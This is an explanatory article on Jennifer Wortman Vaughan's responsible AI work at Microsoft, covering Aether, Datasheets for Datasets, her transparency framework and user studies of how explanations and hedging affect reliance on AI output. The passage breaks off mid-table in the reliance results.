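# Jennifer Wortman Vaughan on responsible AI at Microsoft and its link to AI safety

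## What has Jennifer Wortman Vaughan done in Microsoft's responsible AI work?

Jennifer (Jenn) Wortman Vaughan is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in New York City who studies how people understand and use AI systems. Much of her work is in responsible AI, the practice of building and using AI so that it is fair, transparent, reliable and safe. It overlaps with AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including accidents, misuse and loss of human control. She has co-chaired the transparency working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory body on AI ethics. She also co-authored *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal for documenting the data used to train AI models.

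She is a Senior Principal Research Manager. On her home page, *Jenn Wortman Vaughan*, she lists her current themes as meaningful human engagement with AI, transparency and interpretability, AI evaluation, and responsible AI in practice. She is particularly interested in AI that "augments, rather than replaces, human abilities".

### From theorems to experiments with people

The fullest account of her path is Radical AI's *Designing for Intelligibility*, a podcast interview from 2020. She told the hosts she was speaking for herself, not for Microsoft. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which contains errors, especially in names (her colleague Sid Suri appears as "Didsbury"), so its wording may not be exact.

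Vaughan went to Stanford for a master's degree, hoping to work on computer graphics. A graphics professor turned her away, and friends steered her into a class on algorithmic economics, which applies computation and game theory to settings such as auctions and markets. She then took a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania with Michael Kearns, one of the few people working in both that field and machine learning. She tried applied machine learning first but found it messy and ad hoc. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from data, suited her better. Papers in both of her fields start with a model of the world and prove theorems from its stated assumptions. A paper on auctions, for example, might assume that bidders have a budget and well-defined preferences, and act to maximize their expected gain. According to her *Bio* page, she then held a fellowship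 at Harvard and an assistant professorship at UCLA before joining Microsoft Research in 2012.

For about a decade she worked on crowdsourcing, the gathering of information or labor from large groups of people. She includes prediction markets in this, where traders bet on future events and the prices combine their beliefs. Her papers used idealized mathematical models of people. Around 2014 she described a new model of incentives for crowd workers to Suri, an expert in behavioral experiments, who dismissed it at once because real crowd workers did not behave that way. She kept asking him how to make it more realistic, and they ended up running experiments together on how workers respond to incentives. She used the results to refine the model.

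The second push came in 2016, at a panel on AI and society in Washington. One panelist claimed that AI systems would soon be good enough to take all the uncertainty out of decision making. Vaughan told Radical AI that this horrified her, because every machine-learning model has uncertainty built into it, whether or not anyone states it. She and her colleague Hanna Wallach spent the next couple of months working out why the claim bothered them. Forecasts at the time gave Hillary Clinton roughly an 80 percent chance of winning the US presidential election. Much of the public treated the result as settled, although a candidate with those odds loses about one time in five.

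Vaughan began to ask how well people understand the predictions that models give them. She looked at the new research on "interpretable" machine learning and found researchers proposing methods without defining interpretability or testing the methods on people. So she recruited colleagues with backgrounds in psychology and started running experiments, first with laypeople and later with data scientists. She joked in the interview that she no longer knew whether she was a theorist. This account is her own, given some years later, and may be tidier than what happened, but her publications clearly show the change of method.

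### Who advises and who decides

Microsoft's responsible AI work has several parts with different powers. One is Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research), which Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded in 2016. Horvitz chaired it, and his website has a history of it, *Aether Committee*. Experts from across the company sit in working groups, each with co-chairs, that study new problems, build tools and write guidance for their own area.

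In its early years, Aether also came close to deciding which AI projects could go ahead. In 2017, an Aether working group drew up criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI. The criteria covered projects whose use or misuse had a significant probability of injuring someone physically or psychologically, affecting a person's legal position or life opportunities, or restricting human rights. These projects went to a special review before deployment. According to Horvitz, some of these reviews led Microsoft to decline customer engagements or limit them.

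That changed in 2019, when Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI under Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel. The office took over the sensitive-use reviews. It also oversees the Responsible AI Standard, a mandatory internal rulebook for product teams that it wrote with Aether's experts. Aether kept the advisory work. It can investigate a technology, warn senior leaders and recommend safeguards. Its cross-company study groups examined GitHub Copilot and GPT-4 months before their general release. But product teams have to follow Aether's recommendations only once someone with authority adopts them, for instance by writing them into the Standard.

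Vaughan belongs to FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), a research group within Microsoft Research. She also works closely with the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), a research group that studies how to measure the behavior of generative AI.

There is little public evidence of Aether's standing in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's *Data Documentation* project page still listed two project members with Aether job titles in February 2026, so the name was at least in use. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) leaves Aether out of its account of people and processes. It describes a Responsible AI Council under Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, with division-level leaders and "champions" in the product groups below it. The omission may mean little, because the passage concerns accountability and Aether's role is advisory. Microsoft's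 formal processes have meanwhile grown. The Office of Responsible AI's sensitive-use team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. In early 2026 Microsoft also revised its framework for the most advanced models to clarify how it tracks loss of control, a central concern of AI safety.

In 2020 Radical AI introduced Vaughan as leading efforts on transparency, intelligibility and explanation under Aether. A November 2024 copy of her Microsoft profile, *Jennifer Wortman Vaughan*, lists her as co-chair of Aether's transparency working group. The July 2026 version, *Jenn Wortman Vaughan*, mentions FATE and STAC but not Aether, and her 2026 biography doesn't mention Aether either. She may have stepped down, the group may have changed, or she may simply have rewritten the page, but no public statement explains the omission.

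### Datasheets for Datasets

Vaughan's best-documented contribution to practice began as a research paper, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), on which she is the fourth of seven authors. Timnit Gebru, the first author, did much of the work while at Microsoft. The idea came from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no such custom, so a developer could train a model on a downloaded dataset without learning who had collected the data, from whom, or for what purpose.

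The method is a long list of open questions, in groups that follow the life of a dataset:

- **Motivation:** who made the dataset, for what purpose, and with whose money.
- **Composition:** what it contains, what is missing, whether it is a sample, and which groups of people it identifies.
- **Collection:** how the data came in, who gathered it and for what pay, and whether the people in it knew and consented.
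- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling:** what the creators changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data.
- **Uses:** what others have done with it, and what nobody should do with it.
- **Distribution:** who may have it, and under what license.
- **Maintenance:** who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

Dataset creators read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they can spot problems early, and then answer each group of questions at the relevant stage. This serves the paper's first purpose, to make creators reflect on their assumptions while they can still change course. The other purpose is to give people who did not make the dataset enough information to judge whether it suits their task. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process because creators would not reflect if software filled in the answers.

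They illustrated the idea with Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known collection of news photographs that researchers released in 2007. A few of the answers, in condensed form:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is it for? | Studying face recognition in uncontrolled conditions; the specific task is to tell whether two photographs show the same person |
| How large is it? | 13,233 images of 5,749 people |
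| Who is in it? | No breakdown at release; a later study found 77.5% male, 83.5% White and 1.57% aged 20 or under |
| Did the people consent? | No; the images came from news stories |
| Did anyone conduct an ethical review? | Unknown |

A developer planning a system to recognize schoolchildren could see from the third answer that a good score on this dataset would mean very little. The example shows what a datasheet can tell a user. But Vaughan and her coauthors filled in the sheet themselves from published sources, long after the dataset's release, so the example can't show that answering the questions makes a creator collect data differently.

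The evidence on how people respond to the questions themselves is better. The authors revised the questions over roughly a year, testing them with product teams at two large US technology companies to see where they failed. Teams tended to skip questions about law and ethics when they were grouped in one section, so the authors moved them into the other sections. They also reworded questions that invited a simple yes or no. On the advice of outside lawyers, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for facts relevant to compliance, so that engineers didn't have to make a legal judgment.

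The paper acknowledges that datasheets have drawbacks. Writing one always takes time, and its contents may expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. Nobody can foresee every misuse of a dataset, and a datasheet doesn't prove that its answers are true. Teams will probably write datasheets only if the task fits their existing tools and routines, which for some teams means recording less information.

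Vaughan later studied the practitioners who do this work. With Amy Heger, Liz Marquis, Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Wallach, she wrote *Understanding machine learning practitioners' data documentation perceptions, needs, challenges, and desiderata*. *Right the docs* (2023), a study of documentation for voice data, cites that paper. Heger and Vorvoreanu are the only two people listed with Aether titles on the Data Documentation page, so the research was directly connected to the advisory body. Vaughan's 2026 profile says only in general terms what her studies of practitioners showed, which is that existing tools fall short and need to be adapted to the way people already work.

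Research from elsewhere had similar findings. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organizations, who named documentation among their biggest challenges in building and deploying machine-learning systems. Documentation was therefore still a problem four years after the first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets*, even though the proposal was widely known by then.

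Later work has tried to make datasheets easier to use and to widen their scope. In December 2023, Vaughan and seven co-authors posted *Open Datasheets*, a machine-readable documentation format for open datasets. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) cites it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes extra questions about security, but finds that only a few are needed because the original list already elicits much of the relevant information.

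### What she made and what the company made

Microsoft's Transparency Notes resemble datasheets, but they are company documents about products. They describe a product's characteristics and limitations so that customers and end users can understand it. In the Radical AI interview, Vaughan mentioned them alongside Google's model cards and IBM's factsheets as something "we" at Microsoft had put out for some products, but she did not claim to have written them. Her group's advice may well have shaped them, given its subject, but that is an inference. Vaughan did co-write "Datasheets for Datasets", which reported by January 2020 that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to pilot datasheets inside product teams.

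Microsoft has since extended its documentation to more kinds of technology. In 2026 it introduced templates for "cards" describing AI applications and platform services, and it had published 20 of these cards by the time of its report. It also publishes summaries of training data for some models, partly because California and the European Union now require some of the disclosure that Gebru and colleagues proposed as a voluntary practice.

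### Two objections

Vaughan told Radical AI that someone in the field had been "trolling" the datasheets project by saying that data documentation is not research, and that others had questioned whether she was still a computer scientist. She replied that the most important open problems in machine learning concern people, or sometimes processes, and that datasheets address a process problem. Based on what she saw day to day in industry, she thought this work mattered more than the theory that had won her awards.

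Plenty of important work is not research, but the trials with product teams are a stronger defense against the charge of triviality. Nobody could have known, without watching engineers use the form, that they would skip a section on ethics yet answer similar questions elsewhere in it.

A more serious criticism is that companies set aside their ethics work when it conflicts with a commercial deadline. In March 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that the company had eliminated its Ethics and Society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team, whose job was to turn the principles of the Office of Responsible AI into product design, had about 30 members at its peak in 2020 and roughly seven after a reorganization in October 2022. In a recording from the time of the reorganization, John Montgomery, a corporate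 vice president, told staff that pressure from the top to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high".

The team had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's image generator, could imitate living artists closely enough to threaten their livelihoods. Employees told Platformer that the company launched the tool in test countries without adopting the team's proposed remedies, such as blocking artists' names as prompts. Microsoft responded that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. It also responded to the layoff, saying that over six years it had added people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Meyer (2023) took a more pessimistic view of the layoff in his Fortune report, *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*.

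Ethics and Society was separate from FATE, Aether and the Office of Responsible AI, and Schiffer and Newton do not mention Vaughan. Her profile still listed the Aether role twenty months later. The episode is still relevant to her position because an advisory group has no more power to hold back a launch than that team had. Its influence depends on leaders wanting its advice or being required to take it.

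## What does she mean by transparency, and by a human-centered approach to it?

Vaughan divides transparency into three parts: keeping records, being open with others, and making sure that the people concerned can understand the system. She took the division from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019, and replaced one of its terms. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, a book chapter, define the parts roughly as follows:

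- **Traceability:** those who develop or deploy a system document their goals, definitions, design choices and assumptions.
- **Communication:** they are open about how they use machine learning and about its limitations.
- **Intelligibility:** stakeholders, meaning anyone who builds, uses, regulates or is affected by the system, can understand and monitor its behavior as far as their own goals require.

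Traceability comes first, because a company can't disclose information that nobody recorded. Vaughan described it to Radical AI as being transparent with yourself and your own team. She classed datasheets as traceability and Transparency Notes as communication. A company can achieve both traceability and communication and still fail at intelligibility, for example by publishing a complete and accurate document that its customers can't understand.

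### Intelligible to whom?

The EU group divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Vaughan finds "explainability" too narrow, because an explanation is only one way to help someone understand a system. Her chapter with Wallach describes a tool that sorts a model's errors into groups. The tool's developers tried it on a commercial program that guesses gender from photographs, and found high error rates for women with short hair, no make-up and no smile. The tool shows a developer where the program fails, without explaining any single guess.

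Her other reason is that something can only be intelligible to someone, so the word keeps attention on a particular person. It also has a longer history in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Her earlier papers used "interpretability", and she returned to that word in the slides for a later talk, *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*. The disagreement with the EU group is smaller than the change of term suggests, since the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) already call for explanations adapted to the stakeholder concerned.

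By a human-centered approach, Vaughan means designing and testing a tool with particular stakeholders, in their own setting, to see whether it helps them do what they are trying to do. This differs from keeping a human in the loop, where a person takes part in the system's operation, for instance by approving each decision. The EU guidelines class that as human oversight, not transparency. Vaughan told Radical AI that keeping humans in the loop is sometimes appropriate. But a hospital could require a doctor to approve every recommendation a system makes, even if nobody had tested the system's explanations with doctors.

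Wortman Vaughan and Wallach illustrate how much people's goals differ. In the 1990s, researchers built several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One consisted of rules that a person could read, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk. Hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well, and the data recorded their good outcomes but not the reason for them. Readable rules served the researchers' goal of finding bugs. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what to change. A counterfactual explanation, such as "with less debt you would have got the loan", meets that need but does little for a data scientist debugging the model.

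### What language models add

In August 2023, Vaughan and Q. Vera Liao, a colleague at Microsoft Research, applied this thinking to large language models (LLMs), which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) defines transparency as giving relevant stakeholders an appropriate understanding of what a system can do, where it fails, how it works and how to control it. Liao and Vaughan focus on what information to disclose, and acknowledge that other scholars treat transparency as a social relationship or a moral norm.

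A conventional model does one fixed task, such as turning a loan application into a risk score. A language model can summarize, translate, write code and do much else, and even its makers can't predict all of its abilities before they try it. The same prompt can produce different answers on different days, and the provider may update the model without saying what changed. In 2023 no technique gave a complete picture of how such a model reached its output, and the training data was too large and too poorly documented for anyone to survey. Companies also kept much of the information about their models secret. The public learned about the models from marketing and news coverage, and fluent text encouraged people to credit them with human qualities. Liao and Wortman Vaughan add that the race to release products leaves little time to work on transparency.

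Applications add more layers. For example, when a search engine uses a language model to write its answers, a traditional search engine finds web pages to "ground" the answer (supply its material), and filters may screen inputs and outputs. A change to any component can change the answer. The team that builds the product may not own the model and may have access to it only through the provider's interface.

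Liao and Wortman Vaughan return to such a search engine several times, and mention a public figure worried about how it presents their life. Filled out a little, the example gives four people with different needs:

| Person | Goal | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the search engine | Decide whether and how to use the model | What the model does well and badly, how far they can adapt it, and what each update changes |
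| User researching a report | Decide whether to accept an answer | How likely it is to be correct, and which pages support it |
| Auditor | Check the finished product against a standard | How the whole application performs, and how the company tested it |
| Person named in an answer | Get a false statement corrected | What the answers contain about them, where it came from, and whom to contact |

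### Transparency for a purpose

Liao and Wortman Vaughan judge a transparency method by whether it helps a stakeholder reach a goal, and they say designers should state that goal before choosing how to test the method. Some uses therefore need very little transparency. Someone who asks for a comic poem, for example, doesn't need to know about the training data. A person named in a search result may need information about something other than the model, such as how the company handles complaints.

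This makes transparency testable, which is its main advantage over a general call for openness. But somebody has to choose which goals count, and a company that considers only its customers' goals could justify telling an auditor almost nothing. Liao and Wortman Vaughan count auditors and affected people as stakeholders, but they offer no rule for cases where goals conflict. People also don't always know in advance what they are looking for. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule because they could read all the rules, not because anyone had asked about asthma.

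In the roadmap, Liao and Wortman Vaughan give special attention to the goal of an *appropriate* level of trust, which means more trust in a system that deserves it and less in one that doesn't. Technology companies, by contrast, often present transparency as a way to build trust. The earlier chapter describes a system that rated a teacher very differently from one year to the next. An explanation showing that the system relied only on students' test scores would have given the school a reason to trust its ratings less.

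More disclosure doesn't reliably produce this result. In several experiments, some of them Vaughan's own, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong output. With a search engine, it is also unclear whether the user is trusting the language model, the product, the company's brand, or one function of the product. A user might reasonably trust it to find relevant pages but not to summarize them. Liao and Wortman Vaughan acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure whether a language model is trustworthy, or what level of trust would then be appropriate, so the goal is hard to test for now.

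They also distinguish functional understanding, which is knowing what a system can do and how to use it, from mechanistic understanding, which is knowing the parts and processes that produce its output. Most users of the search engine need functional understanding, including some idea of where it tends to fail. A developer tracing a fault needs more mechanistic understanding, and a person named in an answer may need it too. If a false claim came from a web page, that person can ask the page's owner to correct it, but if the model made the claim up, only the companies behind the model and the search engine can do anything about it.

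### Four approaches and what they leave open

**Model reporting** means documenting a model, for example in Google's model cards, which list its intended uses, training data and test results. It mainly supports functional understanding. It is unclear what such a report should contain when the model has no fixed task. Providers often give a list of uses or a few sample answers, and a company can pick samples that make the product look good. Liao and Wortman Vaughan suggest going beyond static documents and letting people try the model on their own material. The search engine's developer could then test it on the queries that customers type. Liao and Wortman Vaughan also ask how developers who adapt a model should report their changes to others, and they found little or no research on this.

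**Publishing evaluation results** requires deciding who the results are for. BIG-bench, a test suite from more than 400 researchers, has over 200 language tasks, which may be useful for tracking research but is hard for anyone else to digest. Scores on human examinations such as the bar exam attract attention, but it is less clear what they measure in a language model. Results for the original model help the search engine's developer decide whether to use it, but they may be irrelevant to the auditor, who has to judge the finished product. Only a study of people using that product can show whether it helps them. Readers also need to know whether the test questions were in the training data, since the model may have memorized the answers.

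**Explanations** are meant to provide mechanistic understanding. Some models are simple enough for people to inspect directly. For others, researchers generate an explanation afterwards, for example by scoring how much each part of the input mattered or by finding a small change that would have altered the output. Many of these methods need access to the model's internals or become impractical at the size of a language model. It is easy to ask the model why it gave an answer, but its reply may not match the process that produced the answer. Liao and Wortman Vaughan therefore leave open what an explanation should be for language models. For the search engine, links to the pages behind an answer could serve as an explanation if the pages support the answer. They cite a study of generative search engines that found many unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. In another study, with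 programmers, Liao and Wortman Vaughan's team found that people mostly wanted explanations to help them write better prompts, not to learn why the model had produced a particular piece of code.

**Communicating uncertainty** means telling people how far to rely on an output. A good estimate is calibrated, meaning that of the answers marked 80 percent likely to be correct, about 80 percent are. A language model calculates the probability of the next piece of text, not the probability that its answer is true. If "New York", "New York City" and "NYC" are all correct, the model may divide its probability among them and appear unsure of a fact that it gets right every time. The user of the search engine wants to know whether the answer is true. The first open question is therefore which kind of uncertainty to report, and it gets harder when an answer is broadly right with one wrong detail. The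 second is how to report it. A number is precise, and "low confidence" is easier to take in. A chatbot can also hedge in ordinary language, but designers must then make sure that the hedges match the real chance of error.

### Gaming, trade secrets and the burden on users

The hosts of Radical AI told Vaughan that politicians and other prominent people study how Twitter selects trending topics so that they can get onto the list, and that openness about the method would help them. She agreed that full transparency can do harm, and said that designers should weigh harms against benefits and find a form of disclosure that suits the case. In her only worked example, a company could protect its trade secrets by withholding a model's weights and training data but still name the features the model uses, or the types of features.

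That is a sensible compromise for trade secrets, but a poor defense against gaming, because a list of features is what a manipulator wants. Publishing the search engine's rules for selecting sources would create the same problem. Its operator could instead show them to an auditor in confidence. Vaughan didn't propose this in the interview, but it fits her view that different people need different information.

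*The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman et al., 2024), a later report that Vaughan wrote with 12 others, covers secrecy more fully than her earlier work. It would let developers redact personal information, trade secrets and details that could assist fraud, misuse or a security breach, but regulations would ultimately determine what a company may leave out. Without that condition the exemption would be very wide, since each company could decide for itself what to keep secret.

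The third objection, from scholars who study technology and society, is that disclosure can shift responsibility from the company to users, who may lack the training to make sense of the information, and that a company can use disclosure to hide things. With a notice under every search result telling people to check the sources, for example, a company would be open about its product's errors but leave users to find them. Liao and Wortman Vaughan largely accept the criticism and say researchers should make information easier to use and look for other ways to hold companies accountable, including outside audits and changes in the law. They also want transparency to come with control. Someone named in a false answer gains little from learning where it came from if they have no way to contest it.

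### Her changing view of regulation

In the 2020 interview, Vaughan was wary of legal requirements for transparency. She said no single form of it would suit every case, and she worried a little that regulators might impose something too stringent. She could see the sense of standards in critical areas such as housing and loans, which were already heavily regulated, but she wanted flexibility elsewhere.

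Three years later, Liao and Wortman Vaughan called the secrecy around language models an "elephant in the room" and wrote that it might not be possible to overcome without policy and regulation to enforce transparency. In May 2024, Chmielinski and colleagues went further, writing that documentation "should be mandatory" for anyone who creates, uses or sells datasets, models or AI systems, though they said it was not enough on its own to hold companies accountable.

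These positions conflict less than they seem to. The 2020 worry was about rules that prescribe one form of transparency, while the later statements are about companies that disclose too little in any form. Chmielinski and colleagues still reject a one-size-fits-all approach. They would require some basic facts for every system, such as its intended use, and let the other requirements vary. For example, a system that looks for cancer in scans should report how many cases it misses, while overall accuracy may be enough for a spam filter. Even so, the scope has grown from a few regulated industries to all of AI. Vaughan was willing to sign the two later texts, but they have co-authors and may not put things as she would herself.

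Events since then support the concern about secrecy. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI developers, not including Microsoft, on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of October 2023, two months after the roadmap appeared. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and a different set of companies, but some developers also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Disclosure was weakest on training data, computing power, and the use and effects of the models. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests, information that Liao and Wortman Vaughan had asked for in 2023.

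The index counts what companies publish but doesn't measure whether anyone understands it, so it is little evidence of intelligibility in Vaughan's sense. The form of the documents suggests that readers find them hard to understand. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. This flexibility makes it harder for an auditor to compare two products.

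Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure, notably in the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the rest. Most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies, and companies that were already more open may have been more likely to sign. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the subjects where it is lowest. The law can increase disclosure on those subjects, as it did with Microsoft's summaries of training data.

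## Do explanations and stated uncertainty help people catch AI errors?

Laws can make companies disclose more information, but only tests with people can show whether that information is helpful. Vaughan has co-written a series of studies that run such tests. Most of them concern appropriate reliance, which Microsoft's March 2024 guidance defines as accepting correct AI output and rejecting incorrect output. Several measure overreliance, which is accepting incorrect output, by deliberately giving people wrong output and counting how often they accept it.

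### Models that people can see into

In the late 2010s, many researchers assumed that people would make better use of a model if it was simple and they could see how it worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Four groups had a model and a fifth had none. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and people saw either its formula (dollars per bathroom, per square foot and so on) or only its prediction. The predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so those four groups differed only in what they could see of the model.

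People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model alone was more accurate than people who adjusted its predictions.

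The last two apartments were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. For the other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the group without a model came closest to the real price.

A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had much the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the bathrooms because the formula overloaded them with information. The last two experiments fit that explanation. People who could see the formula corrected errors better if they had made their own estimates before seeing the model. And when a note on the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between visible and hidden formulas almost disappeared.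 The explanation is plausible, but the finding about errors rests on two apartments, one of them invented, and participants in the first two experiments earned the same fee however well they guessed.

Those participants were laypeople, and experts might have done better. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each examined a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They each used one of two popular tools that chart how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, most of them faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a spike in predicted income at that age.

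On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, and only four people noticed the one involving age. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, so they were paying some attention to the content. But few people in either group voiced suspicion, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Only 18.3 percent of all participants rated its readiness low. Experienced data scientists were less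 likely to be misled.

People also read the charts more accurately when the tool displayed a model built to be simple than when it explained a complex model after the fact. The survey did not let people explore the data themselves, as they would at work, which may have made the problems harder to spot. But the 11 people in the first study could explore the data, and they missed most of the problems too.

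### Uncertainty about words and uncertainty about facts

Instead of explaining an output, a system can warn people which parts of it are doubtful. Language models already calculate the generation probability, which is the probability that the model will produce a particular word or piece of a word in a given context, but this can be a misleading measure of doubt. It falls when there are several ways to say the same thing. For example, a model might give a train time as "3:30", "half past three", "three thirty" or "thirty minutes past three", each with a probability of 0.25, even though the probability that it will give that time is 1. A model can also give one phrasing of a false answer a probability close to 1.

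Computer code has the same problem. A programmer can call a new variable almost anything, so each possible name has a low probability even though none is wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which Vaughan co-wrote, compared two ways of highlighting doubtful code. Thirty programmers at a large US technology company each corrected three short programs that OpenAI's Codex model had written with mistakes in them. One program had no highlights, another had highlights on the pieces with the lowest generation probability, and the third had highlights on the pieces a programmer was most likely to change. To predict those changes, the researchers had six other programmers correct each program beforehand and highlighted whatever at least four of them had edited.

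Highlighting by generation probability did not help. People took an average of 9.6 minutes with it, 9.3 minutes with no highlights and 8.6 minutes with highlighting by predicted edits. Only the difference in time between the two kinds of highlighting was clearly significant. The corrected programs passed 50 percent of their tests with predicted edits, 38 percent with no highlights and 30 percent with generation probability, but with so few participants those differences could be due to chance.

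The highlights based on predicted edits changed what people edited. People left 35 percent of the highlighted pieces untouched, compared with 54 percent of the same pieces without highlights. They largely ignored the highlights based on generation probability, leaving 74 percent of those pieces untouched with highlights and 77 percent without.

A ten-minute limit on each program makes these results harder to interpret, since it cut off 70 percent of the attempts without highlights and the same share of those with highlights based on generation probability. The predicted edits were also based on edits by people who had already fixed the same programs. The experiment therefore shows what excellent highlights can do, but a product working on new code would have worse ones. Even excellent highlights may mislead people. In one program, deleting the single highlighted character passed every test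 supplied but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine people with that highlight submitted the faulty version, about the same proportion as in the other groups, but they did so faster.

Vaughan has also tested hedging in ordinary language. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could also search the web.

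| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedging | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedging | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedging significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedging had smaller effects that were not significant. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain in accuracy to people accepting fewer wrong answers.

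The researchers put the hedges on answers at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. People who saw first-person hedges did about as well on answers without a hedge (73.6 percent correct) as on those with one (75.7 percent). Random hedges probably help only when an AI is often wrong. If it were nearly always right, they would mostly lead people to doubt correct answers. Hedges that matched the real chance of error could do better, but the experiment didn't test them.

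First-person hedging also made people less inclined to use the system, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid such hedging. The group without AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, was the most accurate and was faster than the group whose AI never hedged. This comparison reflects an AI that was wrong half the time.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people never relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". They relied on it 52 percent of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 percent after "I'm quite sure it's", although many speakers would use those two phrases almost interchangeably. These effects are far larger than the six-point drop in the medical experiment, where people had a full answer with links. A designer could not guess these numbers, which supports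 Vaughan's insistence on testing the exact wording with users.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers even when nobody asks. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how those reasons affect people's judgment. They use "explanation" to mean the supporting details in an answer, which don't necessarily describe how the model reached it.

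They began by watching 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. In a second round, participants tried follow-up prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again", which changed the final answer in only three of 47 cases. Some people became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself and others checked its sources, both of which seemed to help. Over both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.

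In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know this. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to do their own searches.

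| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

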